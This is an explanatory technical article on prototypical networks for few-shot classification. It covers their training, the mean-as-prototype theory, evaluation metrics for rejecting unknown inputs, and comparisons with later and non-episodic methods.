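# Prototypical networks and few-shot classification by distance, with uncertainty and rejection of unknown inputs

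## What is few-shot classification, and how is rejection of unknown inputs measured?

Few-shot classification is a machine learning task in which a program sorts inputs into classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each class. It is useful when labels are expensive or examples are rare, as in medicine or the study of uncommon animals. A prototypical network, one of the simplest methods for the task, averages the examples of each class into one point and assigns an input to the class whose point is nearest. Like most related methods, it always picks one of the given classes, even when the input belongs to none of them.

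*Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a customer of IBM's Watson Assistant who is building a bot to manage teleconferences. The customer enters a few example sentences for each intent, meaning each thing a user may want, such as "You can end the meeting now" or "Can you schedule my dentist's appointment?" An intent may have fewer than 20 examples, because experts have to label them by hand. Some users then type messages that fit no intent, such as "My birthday is coming!" or "blah blah". A bot without a reject option will treat these messages as one of its known intents and book an appointment or end the meeting.

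The labelled sentences are called the support set, and a new message is called a query. The number of classes is called the way and the number of labelled examples per class is called the shot, so three intents with five sentences each make a 3-way 5-shot task. "Few" has no official upper limit, but *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2020) puts it at under twenty examples per class. A trained neural network, called the encoder, turns each sentence or image into a vector, called its embedding.

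Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), who introduced prototypical networks in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, write that training a network on the support set "would severely overfit". A small image network such as ResNet-18 has about eleven million adjustable weights, and a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 pictures. Countless settings of the weights label all 25 correctly, including settings that respond to the grass behind the dogs, and the good settings can't be told from the bad ones using those pictures alone. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reports "massive overfitting" from this kind of training, though it sometimes helped. On one image benchmark, it raised a baseline's accuracy from 46.0% to 52.2% with five examples per class, but did not help with one (36.6% before, 36.2% after).

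Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, found that larger networks tend to do better at one-shot classification, perhaps because their weights are learned from many earlier tasks rather than from the few images available for the new one.

Those earlier tasks are called episodes. To make one, the experimenter draws a few classes from a large labelled collection and takes some examples of each as the support set and others as queries. The experimenter then adjusts the encoder slightly to reduce the error on the queries, and draws classes again for the next episode. Vinyals and colleagues introduced this practice on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Test episodes use classes that never occurred in training.

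Metric learning trains an encoder to place embeddings of the same class close together and embeddings of different classes far apart. Adding a new class requires no further training. The encoder embeds the new class's examples once, and a query is labeled by comparing its embedding with theirs.

Matching networks, from the same 2016 paper, compare the query with every support example separately. A softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to one, and the network predicts the class whose examples have the largest total weight. *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed relation networks, which replace the fixed distance with a learned one. A second small network takes the features of the query and of a class together and outputs a relation score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest.

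Optimisation-based methods instead retrain the model on the support set. The best known, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training give a good classifier.

Four image datasets recur in this research:

- Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 people's drawings of each.
- miniImageNet has 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, usually 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.
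- tieredImageNet has 608 classes in 34 broad categories, and each category falls wholly on one side of the training/test split.
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

In the usual miniImageNet split, "pipe organ" is a training class and "electric guitar" is a test class, so the test classes are less new than they look. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) introduced tieredImageNet, which splits classes by broad category to keep related ones, such as musical instruments, together. The degree of separation still varies. The test category "working dog" is close to the hounds and terriers in the training set, while "geological formation" is not close to any training category.

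### Three kinds of problematic input

Suppose somebody wants to find the Newfoundlands and the pugs in a large folder of dog photographs, and has labelled a few of each as a support set. The folder also contains Labradors and Tibetan terriers. Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), who use this example in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, call the Labrador "out-of-support" because it comes from the same source as the labelled pictures but its class is missing from the support set. The problem is more commonly called open-set recognition. It is awkward in the few-shot setting because whether a class is unknown depends only on the episode. If the next support set contains Labradors but no pugs, the same Labrador photograph becomes known.

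To simulate the unknown inputs of real use, experimenters draw some queries from classes that they have left out of the support set. A training example used this way is called a pseudo-unknown.

A scanned handwritten digit in the dog folder is an out-of-distribution input, which is usually easier to catch, as Liu and colleagues note. Out-of-distribution inputs also include more than new classes. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a semantic shift, where the class is new, from a covariate shift, where only the appearance is new. A cartoon of a pug is a covariate shift, so open-set recognition should still label it a pug, though an out-of-distribution detector may well be right to flag it.

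An input can also be hard to classify even when one of the known labels is correct. For example, a close-up of black fur could be a Newfoundland or a black pug, and the picture doesn't show enough to tell which. Liu and colleagues list rejecting examples that are too hard to classify as a separate problem. It also needs a different response. The close-up only calls for a second photograph, whereas a run of Labradors, a breed outside the known classes, suggests adding a class.

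Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers use these names interchangeably. Even a single paper can use one name for different tasks. Tan and colleagues test "out-of-domain" detection on two datasets. In the chatbot dataset, the unknown messages fit none of the intents. In the other, the classes are positive and negative product reviews, and the inputs to reject are reviews from a different product category, which are also positive or negative. A good result on the reviews is therefore weak evidence that a method can reject unknown classes.

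### Measures, on ten queries

A classifier with a reject option computes a rejection score for each query, such as the distance to the nearest intent, and rejects the query if the score is above a threshold. The table lists ten invented messages to the teleconference bot in order of score. Five belong to one of the three intents and five do not.

| Message | True intent | Nearest intent | Rejection score |
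|---|---|---|---|
| End the call please | end | end | 0.10 |
| My meeting with the bank ended badly | none | end | 0.15 |
| Book the dentist for Tuesday | schedule | schedule | 0.20 |
| What can you do? | help | help | 0.25 |
| We are finished here | end | end | 0.35 |
| Is that dentist any good? | none | schedule | 0.45 |
| How do I help my son with maths? | none | help | 0.50 |
| Can you help me find a slot on Friday? | schedule | help | 0.60 |
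| I turn forty tomorrow | none | schedule | 0.75 |
| asdf asdf | none | help | 0.90 |

Closed-set accuracy is measured on the known messages only, without rejection. The nearest intent is correct for four of the five, so accuracy is 80%. The one error is the Friday message, which lies between two intents.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the rejection scores, not on the class labels. It is the probability that a random unknown query has a higher rejection score than a random known one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The five unknown and five known messages here form 25 pairs. The bank message scores higher than one known message, the dentist and maths messages each score higher than four, and the last two unknown messages each score higher than all five. The unknown message therefore scores higher in 19 of the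 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 76%.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With unknown messages as the target, precision is the share of rejected messages that really are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown messages that the bot rejects. As the threshold is lowered from the top, precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/9 at the points where another unknown message is rejected, which averages 82%. With known messages as the target, the same ten scores give 77%. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) distinguishes the two versions as AUPR-OUT and AUPR-IN. AUPR also depends on the share of queries that are targets. A score no better than random gets about 50% when half the queries are targets and about 10% when a tenth are.

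The equal error rate comes from biometrics, where it is still standard. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unknown queries accepted equals the share of known queries rejected. In this example, any threshold between 0.35 and 0.45 accepts one in five unknown queries (the bank message) and rejects one in five known queries (the Friday message), so the equal error rate is 20%. A lower rate is better.

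A chatbot builder may not want an even balance, because users will complain if their proper requests are rejected. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is the share of unknown queries accepted when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of known ones. With only five known messages, all five must pass, so a single one with a bad score raises the threshold to 0.60, and three of the five unknown messages (60%) pass too. The same thing happens in real tests. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026), the method with the best AUROC on one of four test set-ups had an FPR95 of 90.67%, compared with 70.89% for a rival method.

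FPR95 depends on which class of query a paper treats as positive. *Open Horizons* (2025) treats unknown queries as positive. Taken literally, this makes FPR95 the share of known queries wrongly rejected when the system rejects 95% of the unknown ones, which is 80% in the example rather than 60%.

None of these numbers covers the whole job, which is to reject the unknown messages and also label the known ones correctly. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, adapted a curve from face recognition for this purpose, the open-set classification rate (OSCR). For a threshold $\tau$ it uses two quantities:

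$$\text{CCR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{known queries with the right label and score}\le\tau}{\text{all known queries}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{unknown queries with score}\le\tau}{\text{all unknown queries}}$$

The OSCR curve plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false positive rate as the threshold rises, and papers usually report the area under it. This area is also the share of known-unknown pairs in which the known query has the lower score and the right label. The Friday message has a lower score than two unknown messages but the wrong label, so those two pairs don't count, leaving 17 of 25, or 68%. If the mistake had instead been on "End the call please", the bot's most confident answer, accuracy would still be 80% and AUROC still 76%, but the OSCR area would drop to 56%.

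The area under the OSCR curve therefore cannot exceed closed-set accuracy or AUROC, and a method can raise it by labelling known queries better without rejecting unknown ones any better. A single OSCR figure does not show whether labelling or rejection improved. Van den Bergh and colleagues treat joint measures as the main test but still report accuracy and AUROC alongside them.

Tied scores can make areas under the curve impossible to compare. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that some networks give so many queries a probability of 1 that no threshold yields a low false positive rate, so the left end of the curve is missing. Ties may also explain an odd result in Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*. For one plain softmax model, the OSCR figure is higher than the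 AUROC on three of five video datasets (63.61 against 58.92 on diving videos), which the definitions rule out if both come from the same queries and scores. A different way of averaging over tasks would also explain it.

AUROC, AUPR and the OSCR area also leave out the choice of threshold, and the equal error rate uses a threshold chosen with the unknown queries available. The chatbot builder has to choose a threshold before seeing them. A model with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions at the chosen threshold. In another of Berti and colleagues' results, on a standard set of human action videos called UCF101, the same softmax model had a closed-set accuracy of 95.48% and an AUROC of 86.79%. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, its decisions to accept or reject were right only 51.20% of the time, on a test where half the queries were unknown.

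## How does a prototypical network learn and classify?

The teleconference bot rejected a message that was too far from the nearest intent. In a prototypical network, that distance is between the message's embedding and the intent's prototype, the mean of the intent's embedded support examples.

### From support examples to probabilities

Write $f$ for the encoder and $S_k$ for the support examples of class $k$. The prototype of the class is

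$$\mathbf{c}_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}_i\in S_k} f(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

where $|S_k|$ is the number of support examples. For a query $\mathbf{x}$, the network measures the distance $d$ from $f(\mathbf{x})$ to every prototype and puts the negative distances through a softmax:

$$p(y=k\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{\exp(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_k))}{\sum_j \exp(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_j))}$$

The minus sign gives the nearest prototype the highest probability. The formula works with any distance, but Snell and colleagues mostly use the squared Euclidean distance, which their tables label "Euclidean".

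Take a task with two classes and an encoder that outputs two numbers. Class A has support embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), so its prototype is (0, 0). Class B has (3, 0) and (5, 0), so its prototype is (4, 0). A query with embedding (1, 0) is at squared distance 1 from A and 9 from B, which gives

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-9}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}}\approx 0.9997$$

Without squaring, the distances would be 1 and 3, and the probability would be only 0.88. Either way, the probability depends only on the difference between the distances. Adding 100 to both would not change it, which is a problem for unknown queries.

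A matching network with the same squared distance would compare the query with all four support examples separately. The squared distances are 2 and 2 for class A and 4 and 16 for class B. The softmax gives A's examples a total weight of 0.94, so the matching network picks the same class as the prototypical network, but with less confidence. With one support example per class, the prototype is that example and the two methods are identical. With more examples, a matching network stores every support embedding, while a prototypical network stores one vector per class.

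Mensink and colleagues proposed a nearest-class-mean classifier in 2013 so that new classes could be added to an image classifier without retraining. They used a linear embedding and expected each new class to come with many examples. In 2017, Snell and colleagues replaced the linear embedding with a deep network and trained it on episodes with only a few examples of each class.

### Training on episodes

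For the 5-shot version of miniImageNet, a training episode runs as follows. The program draws 20 of the 64 training classes at random. From each class's 600 photographs it draws 5 for the support set and then 15 others as queries, so no query contributes to its own class's prototype. It embeds all 400 photographs with the same encoder and computes the 20 prototypes. Each of the 300 queries then gets a loss, the negative log-probability of its true class $k$:

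$$J=-\log p(y=k\mid\mathbf{x})=d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_k)+\log\sum_j\exp(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_j))$$

The program averages the 300 losses, changes the encoder's weights slightly to lower the average, throws the prototypes away and draws new classes.

The first term of the loss pulls a query towards its own prototype. The second pushes it away from all prototypes, and hardest from the ones it is close to. If the query at (1, 0) really belongs to class A, its loss is 0.0003 and training has almost nothing to correct. If it belongs to class B, the loss is 8.0003. With the squared distance, the gradient of the loss with respect to the query's embedding is

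$$2\Big(\sum_j p(y=j\mid\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{c}_j-\mathbf{c}_k\Big)$$

This is twice the difference between the probability-weighted average of the prototypes and the correct prototype. In the example, the weighted average lies almost on A's prototype, so a training step moves the query straight towards B. The prototypes also depend on the encoder, so the same step moves B's prototype towards the query and A's away from it. All images share the encoder's weights, so it cannot move one embedding in isolation. The hope is that changes that separate the training classes will also separate classes that were not in the training data.

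The pseudocode in the 2017 paper mistakenly divides the sum of a class's support embeddings by the number of classes in the episode. The correct divisor is the number of support examples in the class, as in the equation above. The error makes no difference in the two-dimensional example, which has two classes with two examples each, but in a 20-way 5-shot episode it would shrink every prototype to a quarter of its correct length.

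### Why the classifier is linear

With squared Euclidean distance, the negative distance to a prototype expands to

$$-\|f(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2=-\|f(\mathbf{x})\|^2+2\,\mathbf{c}_k^{\top}f(\mathbf{x})-\|\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a linear function of the embedding, with weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k=2\mathbf{c}_k$ and bias $b_k=-\|\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$. An ordinary image classifier ends in a layer of the same form, but it learns the weights directly during training, whereas a prototypical network computes them from the support set.

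In the example, class A has weights (0, 0) and bias 0, and class B has weights (8, 0) and bias −16. The query (1, 0) therefore scores 0 for A and 8 − 16 = −8 for B, a difference of 8, as before. The scores are equal wherever the first coordinate is 2, so the boundary between the classes is a vertical line halfway between the prototypes.

A straight boundary in the embedding space need not be a severe limit for telling dogs from guitars, because the same boundary can be as contorted in pixel space as the encoder makes it. Snell and colleagues suggest that the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task needs, as the lower layers of ordinary deep classifiers do.

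The linear form can also be used to initialize the output layer in MAML, a method that retrains a model for a few steps on each support set. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced this combination, Proto-MAML, in *Meta-Dataset*. The output layer starts at zero in their plain version of MAML. In Proto-MAML, it starts with weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and biases $-\|\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$, so retraining begins from a working prototypical network. Proto-MAML beat the plain version by a wide margin on their benchmark of ten image datasets.

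### Why the mean, and what it assumes about classes

Averaging looks like an arbitrary way to summarise a class. One could also take the median, or the most typical example. The justification comes from a family of distance-like functions called Bregman divergences. Each is built from a strictly convex, differentiable function $\varphi$, a bowl-shaped function with no flat stretches:

$$d_\varphi(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{m})=\varphi(\mathbf{z})-\big[\varphi(\mathbf{m})+\nabla\varphi(\mathbf{m})^{\top}(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{m})\big]$$

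Here $\nabla\varphi$ is the gradient of $\varphi$. The expression in square brackets is the height at $\mathbf{z}$ of the plane that touches the bowl at $\mathbf{m}$. The divergence is the height of the bowl above that plane at $\mathbf{z}$, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ coincide. Choosing $\varphi(\mathbf{z})=\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$ gives the squared Euclidean distance. Other choices give the Mahalanobis distance, which stretches some directions more than others, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between probability distributions.

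Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, proved that the mean is the best single representative of a set of points under any of these divergences. Their argument is short. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the mean of $n$ points and $\mathbf{s}$ any rival representative. Writing out the definition and cancelling terms leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_\varphi(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{s})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_\varphi(\mathbf{z}_i,\boldsymbol{\mu})=d_\varphi(\boldsymbol{\mu},\mathbf{s})\ge 0$$

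so the rival always does worse unless it is the mean itself. Class B shows this in numbers. The average squared distance from its two support examples to their mean (4, 0) is 1. To the rival (3, 0) it is 2, and the difference of 1 is the squared distance between the mean and the rival.

Conversely, among smooth distance functions, only Bregman divergences make the mean the best representative for every set of points. With unsquared Euclidean distance, the mean is not always the best representative. For the points 0, 0 and 9 on a line, the mean is 3 and the distances to it add up to 12, but the distances to 0 add up to only 9.

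Any Bregman divergence, not just squared distance, gives a linear boundary between two classes. The boundary is where a point's divergences from the two prototypes are equal. Setting them equal cancels the term $\varphi(\mathbf{z})$ from both sides, and the rest is linear in $\mathbf{z}$. The boundary is therefore a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in more dimensions, though it need not lie halfway between the prototypes.

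Bregman divergences also connect prototypes to probability distributions. An exponential family is a set of densities of the form

$$p(\mathbf{z}\mid\boldsymbol{\theta})=\exp(\mathbf{z}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta}-\psi(\boldsymbol{\theta}))\,p_0(\mathbf{z})$$

The parameter $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ picks out one member of the family, $p_0$ is a factor that all members share, and $\psi$ makes the total probability equal one. Gaussians with a fixed variance have this form, as do the Poisson and Bernoulli distributions. Now choose $\varphi$ so that $\varphi(\boldsymbol{\mu})=\boldsymbol{\mu}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta}-\psi(\boldsymbol{\theta})$ and $\nabla\varphi(\boldsymbol{\mu})=\boldsymbol{\theta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the distribution. Substituting these turns the exponent into $\varphi(\mathbf{z})-d_\varphi(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu})$, and the density becomes

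$$p(\mathbf{z}\mid\boldsymbol{\theta})=\exp(-d_\varphi(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu}))\,b(\mathbf{z})$$

where $b(\mathbf{z})=\exp(\varphi(\mathbf{z}))\,p_0(\mathbf{z})$ does not depend on which member of the family it is. Banerjee and colleagues proved that every regular exponential family (a mild technical condition) matches exactly one Bregman divergence in this way.

Suppose, then, that embeddings come from a mixture: nature picks class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then draws a point from that class's density. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given point came from class $k$ is

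$$p(y=k\mid\mathbf{z})=\frac{\pi_k\exp(-d_\varphi(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu}_k))}{\sum_j\pi_j\exp(-d_\varphi(\mathbf{z},\boldsymbol{\mu}_j))}$$

The shared factor $b(\mathbf{z})$ cancels. If all classes are equally common and each prototype replaces its class's true mean, the result is the prototypical network's softmax. The support mean is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the class mean, because minimising the average divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood.

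Squared Euclidean distance corresponds to a spherical Gaussian density, which spreads equally in all directions. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ corresponds to the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, so using the plain squared distance assumes a variance of 1/2 in every dimension. The mixture interpretation therefore assumes that each class forms one round cluster, that all the clusters have the same spread, and that the classes are equally common.

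The network's probabilities can be wrong if the classes differ in spread. Suppose class A has variance 1/2, as the network assumes, but class B has variance 4. For the query at (1, 0), the true probability of A drops from 0.9997 to about 0.90. A query at (1.8, 0) is still nearer to A's prototype, so the network would give A a probability of 0.83, but B is actually more likely, with a probability of 0.64.

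Whether this matters in practice depends on the encoder, which can learn to produce round clusters of equal size if that lowers the loss. Snell and colleagues tried giving each class its own variance in each dimension and found no improvement. They took this as a sign that the encoder is flexible enough without the extra parameters, though variance is also very hard to estimate from five examples per class.

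Another reason not to take the Gaussians literally is that training does not directly push the embeddings to be Gaussian. The training loss depends only on the class probabilities, which stay the same if every class's density is multiplied by the same function of $\mathbf{z}$. The trained model can therefore tell the classes apart perfectly even if the mixture poorly describes where embeddings fall, which is a weakness when the task is to spot unusual queries.

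### The 2017 experiments

Snell and colleagues used the same small encoder as earlier work. It has four blocks, each with a layer of 64 filters and a step that halves the image's width and height. The encoder turns a 28 × 28 pixel Omniglot drawing into 64 numbers and an 84 × 84 pixel miniImageNet photograph into 1,600.

Accuracy on Omniglot was already high before prototypical networks. Snell and colleagues trained on 1,200 characters, counted each 90-degree rotation as a new class (4,800 classes in all), and used 60 classes in each training episode. In 5-way tests, accuracy was 98.8% with one example per class and 99.7% with five, compared with 98.1% and 98.9% for matching networks without fine-tuning. The largest gain was in the harder 20-way 1-shot test, where accuracy rose from 93.8% to 96.0%.

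On miniImageNet, prototypical networks reached 49.42% accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tests and 68.20% in 5-way 5-shot tests, where guessing would get 20%. The margins of error over 600 test episodes were 0.78 and 0.66 points. Both results were the best published at the time. The best earlier results in the paper's comparison were 43.56% for one shot, from an extended matching network, and 60.60% for five shots, from a system that learned a rule for updating a classifier's weights.

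Averaging examples can't explain the 1-shot gain, since with one example per class there is nothing to average and the method coincides with a matching network. The gain must come from the distance, the make-up of the training episodes and other details of training. For five shots, Snell and colleagues ran both methods with the same encoder, so we can roughly estimate how much each difference between the methods contributes. The figures below are 5-way 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet after 5-shot training.

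| Method | Classes per training episode | Cosine distance | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching network | 5 | 54.60% | 60.97% |
| Matching network | 20 | 55.77% | 63.66% |
| Prototypical network | 5 | 51.23% | 65.77% |
| Prototypical network | 20 | 51.48% | 68.20% |

Accuracy rises by 13.6 points from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the distance and the number of classes per episode raises a matching network's accuracy by 9.1 points, and switching to prototypes adds the other 4.5. With cosine distance, prototypes lower accuracy by three or four points.

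### Cosine distance and the scale of the softmax

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. It is not a Bregman divergence, so the theoretical justification for using the mean as the class prototype does not apply. Snell and colleagues conjectured that this was the main reason cosine distance performed poorly.

Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, found a more mundane cause, which is that cosine distance only ranges from 0 to 2. Even if a query points exactly at its own prototype and directly away from all the others, the softmax gives the right class a probability of only 65% in a 5-way episode and 28% in a 20-way one, so the loss can never get close to zero. Squared Euclidean distance doesn't limit the probability in this way, because the encoder can always move the classes further apart.

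To fix this, they multiplied the distance by a constant $\alpha$ before the softmax. They chose $\alpha$ on the validation classes and otherwise followed the 2017 set-up closely. With 20-way training, scaling raised the 5-shot accuracy of cosine distance on miniImageNet from 53.9% to 68.1%, compared with 68.9% for squared Euclidean distance. On FC100, a harder dataset of tiny photographs, scaling raised it from 37.1% to 49.6%, compared with 50.3% for squared Euclidean distance. To check whether $\alpha$ was merely acting as a larger step size, they repeated the training with a range of learning rates and got similar accuracy each time.

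This is strong evidence against the Bregman explanation, because scaling closes nearly the whole gap even though scaled cosine distance is still not a Bregman divergence. The theorem about means remains true, but it does not account for the result that Snell and colleagues used it to explain.

The constant $\alpha$ also changes what the encoder learns from each query. When $\alpha$ is very small, training pulls a query towards its own prototype and pushes it away from all the others equally, regardless of their distance. When $\alpha$ is very large, training pushes a query away from only the nearest wrong prototype, and correctly classified queries have no effect, so fewer queries contribute as accuracy rises. Oreshkin and colleagues found that accuracy was best at an intermediate value, which depended on the dataset and the distance metric.

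### How many classes and examples to train with

Training episodes had usually contained the same number of classes as test episodes. Snell and colleagues found that making training harder by using more classes improved accuracy. For 1-shot miniImageNet, going from 5 to 30 classes per training episode raised 5-way test accuracy from 46.14% to 49.42%. For 5-shot, accuracy rose from 65.77% with 5 classes to 68.20% with 20, then fell to 66.79% with 30. The effect was larger on Omniglot, where going from 5 to 60 classes raised 20-way 1-shot accuracy from 92.0% to 96.0%. They suggest that more classes force the encoder to make finer distinctions.

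Part of the gain from extra classes may come from having more queries in each episode. With 15 queries per class, an episode has 300 queries if it has 20 classes but only 75 if it has 5, so each training step averages over four times as much data. *Semi-Supervised and Active Few-Shot Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2017) notes that the learning rate should be adjusted for this, and reports a smaller benefit from extra classes once it is. Longer training also seems to narrow the gap. When Oreshkin and colleagues doubled the number of training steps to 40,000, 5-way training reached 67.7% and 20-way training 68.9%, a difference of 1.2 points, compared with 2.4 in the 2017 figures.

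Training usually works best with the same number of examples per class as the test. With 20-way training on miniImageNet, an encoder trained on 5-shot episodes reached 43.57% accuracy in 1-shot tests, five points below one trained on 1-shot episodes. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) reports a nine-point drop in accuracy for an encoder trained with ten examples per class and tested with one.

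Their explanation starts from the mixture interpretation and assumes Gaussian classes that share one covariance, so their clouds have the same size and shape but need not be round. A query differs randomly from its class's true mean, and so does the prototype, because it averages only $k$ examples. The variance of the gap between them is $1+1/k$ times the variance within the class. This factor is 2 for one example, 1.2 for five and 1.1 for ten. It falls quickly at first and then hardly at all, which fits the common finding that each extra example helps less than the one before.

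With one shot, spread within a class greatly reduces accuracy, so training mostly makes each class compact. With ten shots, averaging cancels much of the effect of that spread, and training does more to move the class means apart. An encoder trained with ten shots therefore leaves its classes loose and loses accuracy when the test provides only one example per class.

In practice, nobody knows in advance how many examples a class will have. The chatbot builder might write three sentences for one intent and fifteen for another. *Semi-Supervised and Active Few-Shot Learning with Prototypical Networks* reduces the problem by varying the number of examples per class between one and five during training. Cao and colleagues instead adjust the embeddings after training, using a linear projection that keeps the directions in which class means differ a lot relative to the spread within classes.

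### Prototypes from descriptions

In the zero-shot version, each class comes with a description instead of examples, and a second learned function turns the description into the prototype. The query still goes through its own encoder, and the softmax over distances stays the same.

Snell and colleagues tested this on the CUB bird photographs. Each species' description was a list of 312 numbers for attributes such as colour, shape and feather pattern. One linear map turned these attributes into the prototype, and another turned image features from a network called GoogLeNet into the query's embedding. They fixed the prototypes' length at one, which helped because attributes and images are such different inputs, but did not constrain the length of the query embeddings. After final training on 150 species, the system picked the right one of 50 new species 54.6% of the time. The best earlier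 method with the same image network had reached 50.9%, and chance is 2%.

### The results since 2017

Later work has reproduced the original miniImageNet results fairly well. Oreshkin and colleagues matched the 5-shot result exactly when they used the original number of training steps. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) repeated the original 30-way and 20-way training and got 48.28% and 66.12%, which are 1.14 and 2.08 points below the original results. It attributes the shortfall to the unavailability of the random seeds and exact settings from the 2017 runs.

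A better encoder improves accuracy far more than any of this. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 1-shot accuracy of 62.29% and 5-shot accuracy of 79.46% for a prototypical network with ResNet-12, an encoder with 12.4 million weights. These results are 13 and 11 points higher than those from 2017, which used the same classification rule. They also put the 2017 method ahead of TADAM, which had the best reported 5-shot accuracy in 2018 and scores 58.50% and 76.70% with the same type of encoder. Some later methods in the paper's comparison score higher, including one from 2021 that reaches 74.51% and 86.60% with an encoder three times as large.

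Small differences in such tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The same comparison lists matching networks at 65.64% accuracy with one example per class, three points above prototypical networks, although in that setting the two methods can differ only in their distance, training and any optional extras. Triantafillou and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that most recent methods had similar accuracy on miniImageNet when their encoders were similar in size.

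The classification rule is still used, often without episodic training. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) applies nearest class means to the embeddings of large pretrained networks, with no further training, as a baseline on nine datasets. It calls the rule "remarkably effective" and notes that it often beats more complex few-shot methods.

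## Do episodes and class means matter, or is a good embedding enough?

The 2017 method trains the encoder on episodes and represents each class by the mean of its examples' embeddings. An encoder trained without episodes can also produce embeddings for class means, so researchers have been able to test the two choices separately.

### Training without episodes

The obvious alternative to episodes is to train one network as an ordinary classifier on all 64 miniImageNet training classes. Removing its output layer leaves the encoder. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues compared this baseline with four episodic methods, using the same optimiser and the same random crops, flips and colour changes for all. For each test task, they froze the baseline's encoder and trained a new linear output layer on the support set. A variant of the baseline scores each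 class by the cosine similarity between the embedding and a learned weight vector, which acts as a kind of prototype.

Earlier comparisons had made the baseline look much weaker than it was. With the four-block encoder from 2017, the crops, flips and colour changes alone raised the baseline's 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 54.50% to 62.53%. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy for that encoder and for ResNet-34, a much deeper one.

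| Method | CUB, four blocks | CUB, ResNet-34 | miniImageNet, four blocks | miniImageNet, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, linear layer | 64.16% | 84.27% | 62.53% | 73.45% |
| Ordinary training, cosine layer | 79.34% | 84.50% | 66.43% | 76.16% |
| Matching network | 75.29% | 86.51% | 63.48% | 68.32% |
| Prototypical network | 76.39% | 87.86% | 64.24% | 74.65% |

On the bird photographs, the linear baseline trails the prototypical network by 12 points with the small encoder and by less than 4 with the deep one. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to reduced spread within classes. Deeper encoders produce tighter classes however they are trained, so a loss that explicitly tightens them helps less. The comparison is slightly unfair to prototypical networks, which were trained with only five classes per episode. With 20 classes per episode, the prototypical network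 with the small encoder reached 66.68% on miniImageNet, level with the cosine baseline.

*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of pretraining with a ResNet-12 and fitted a logistic regression to each test task's support embeddings. Its 5-shot accuracy was 79.64% on miniImageNet and 84.41% on tieredImageNet, compared with 78.63% and 81.56% for MetaOptNet, a strong episodic method that fits a support vector machine inside each episode. Training a second copy of the network to match both the first one's class probabilities and the true labels added about two points. On the ten datasets of Meta-Dataset, the version without the second copy averaged 68.02%, compared with 60.94% when the best earlier result for each dataset is averaged.

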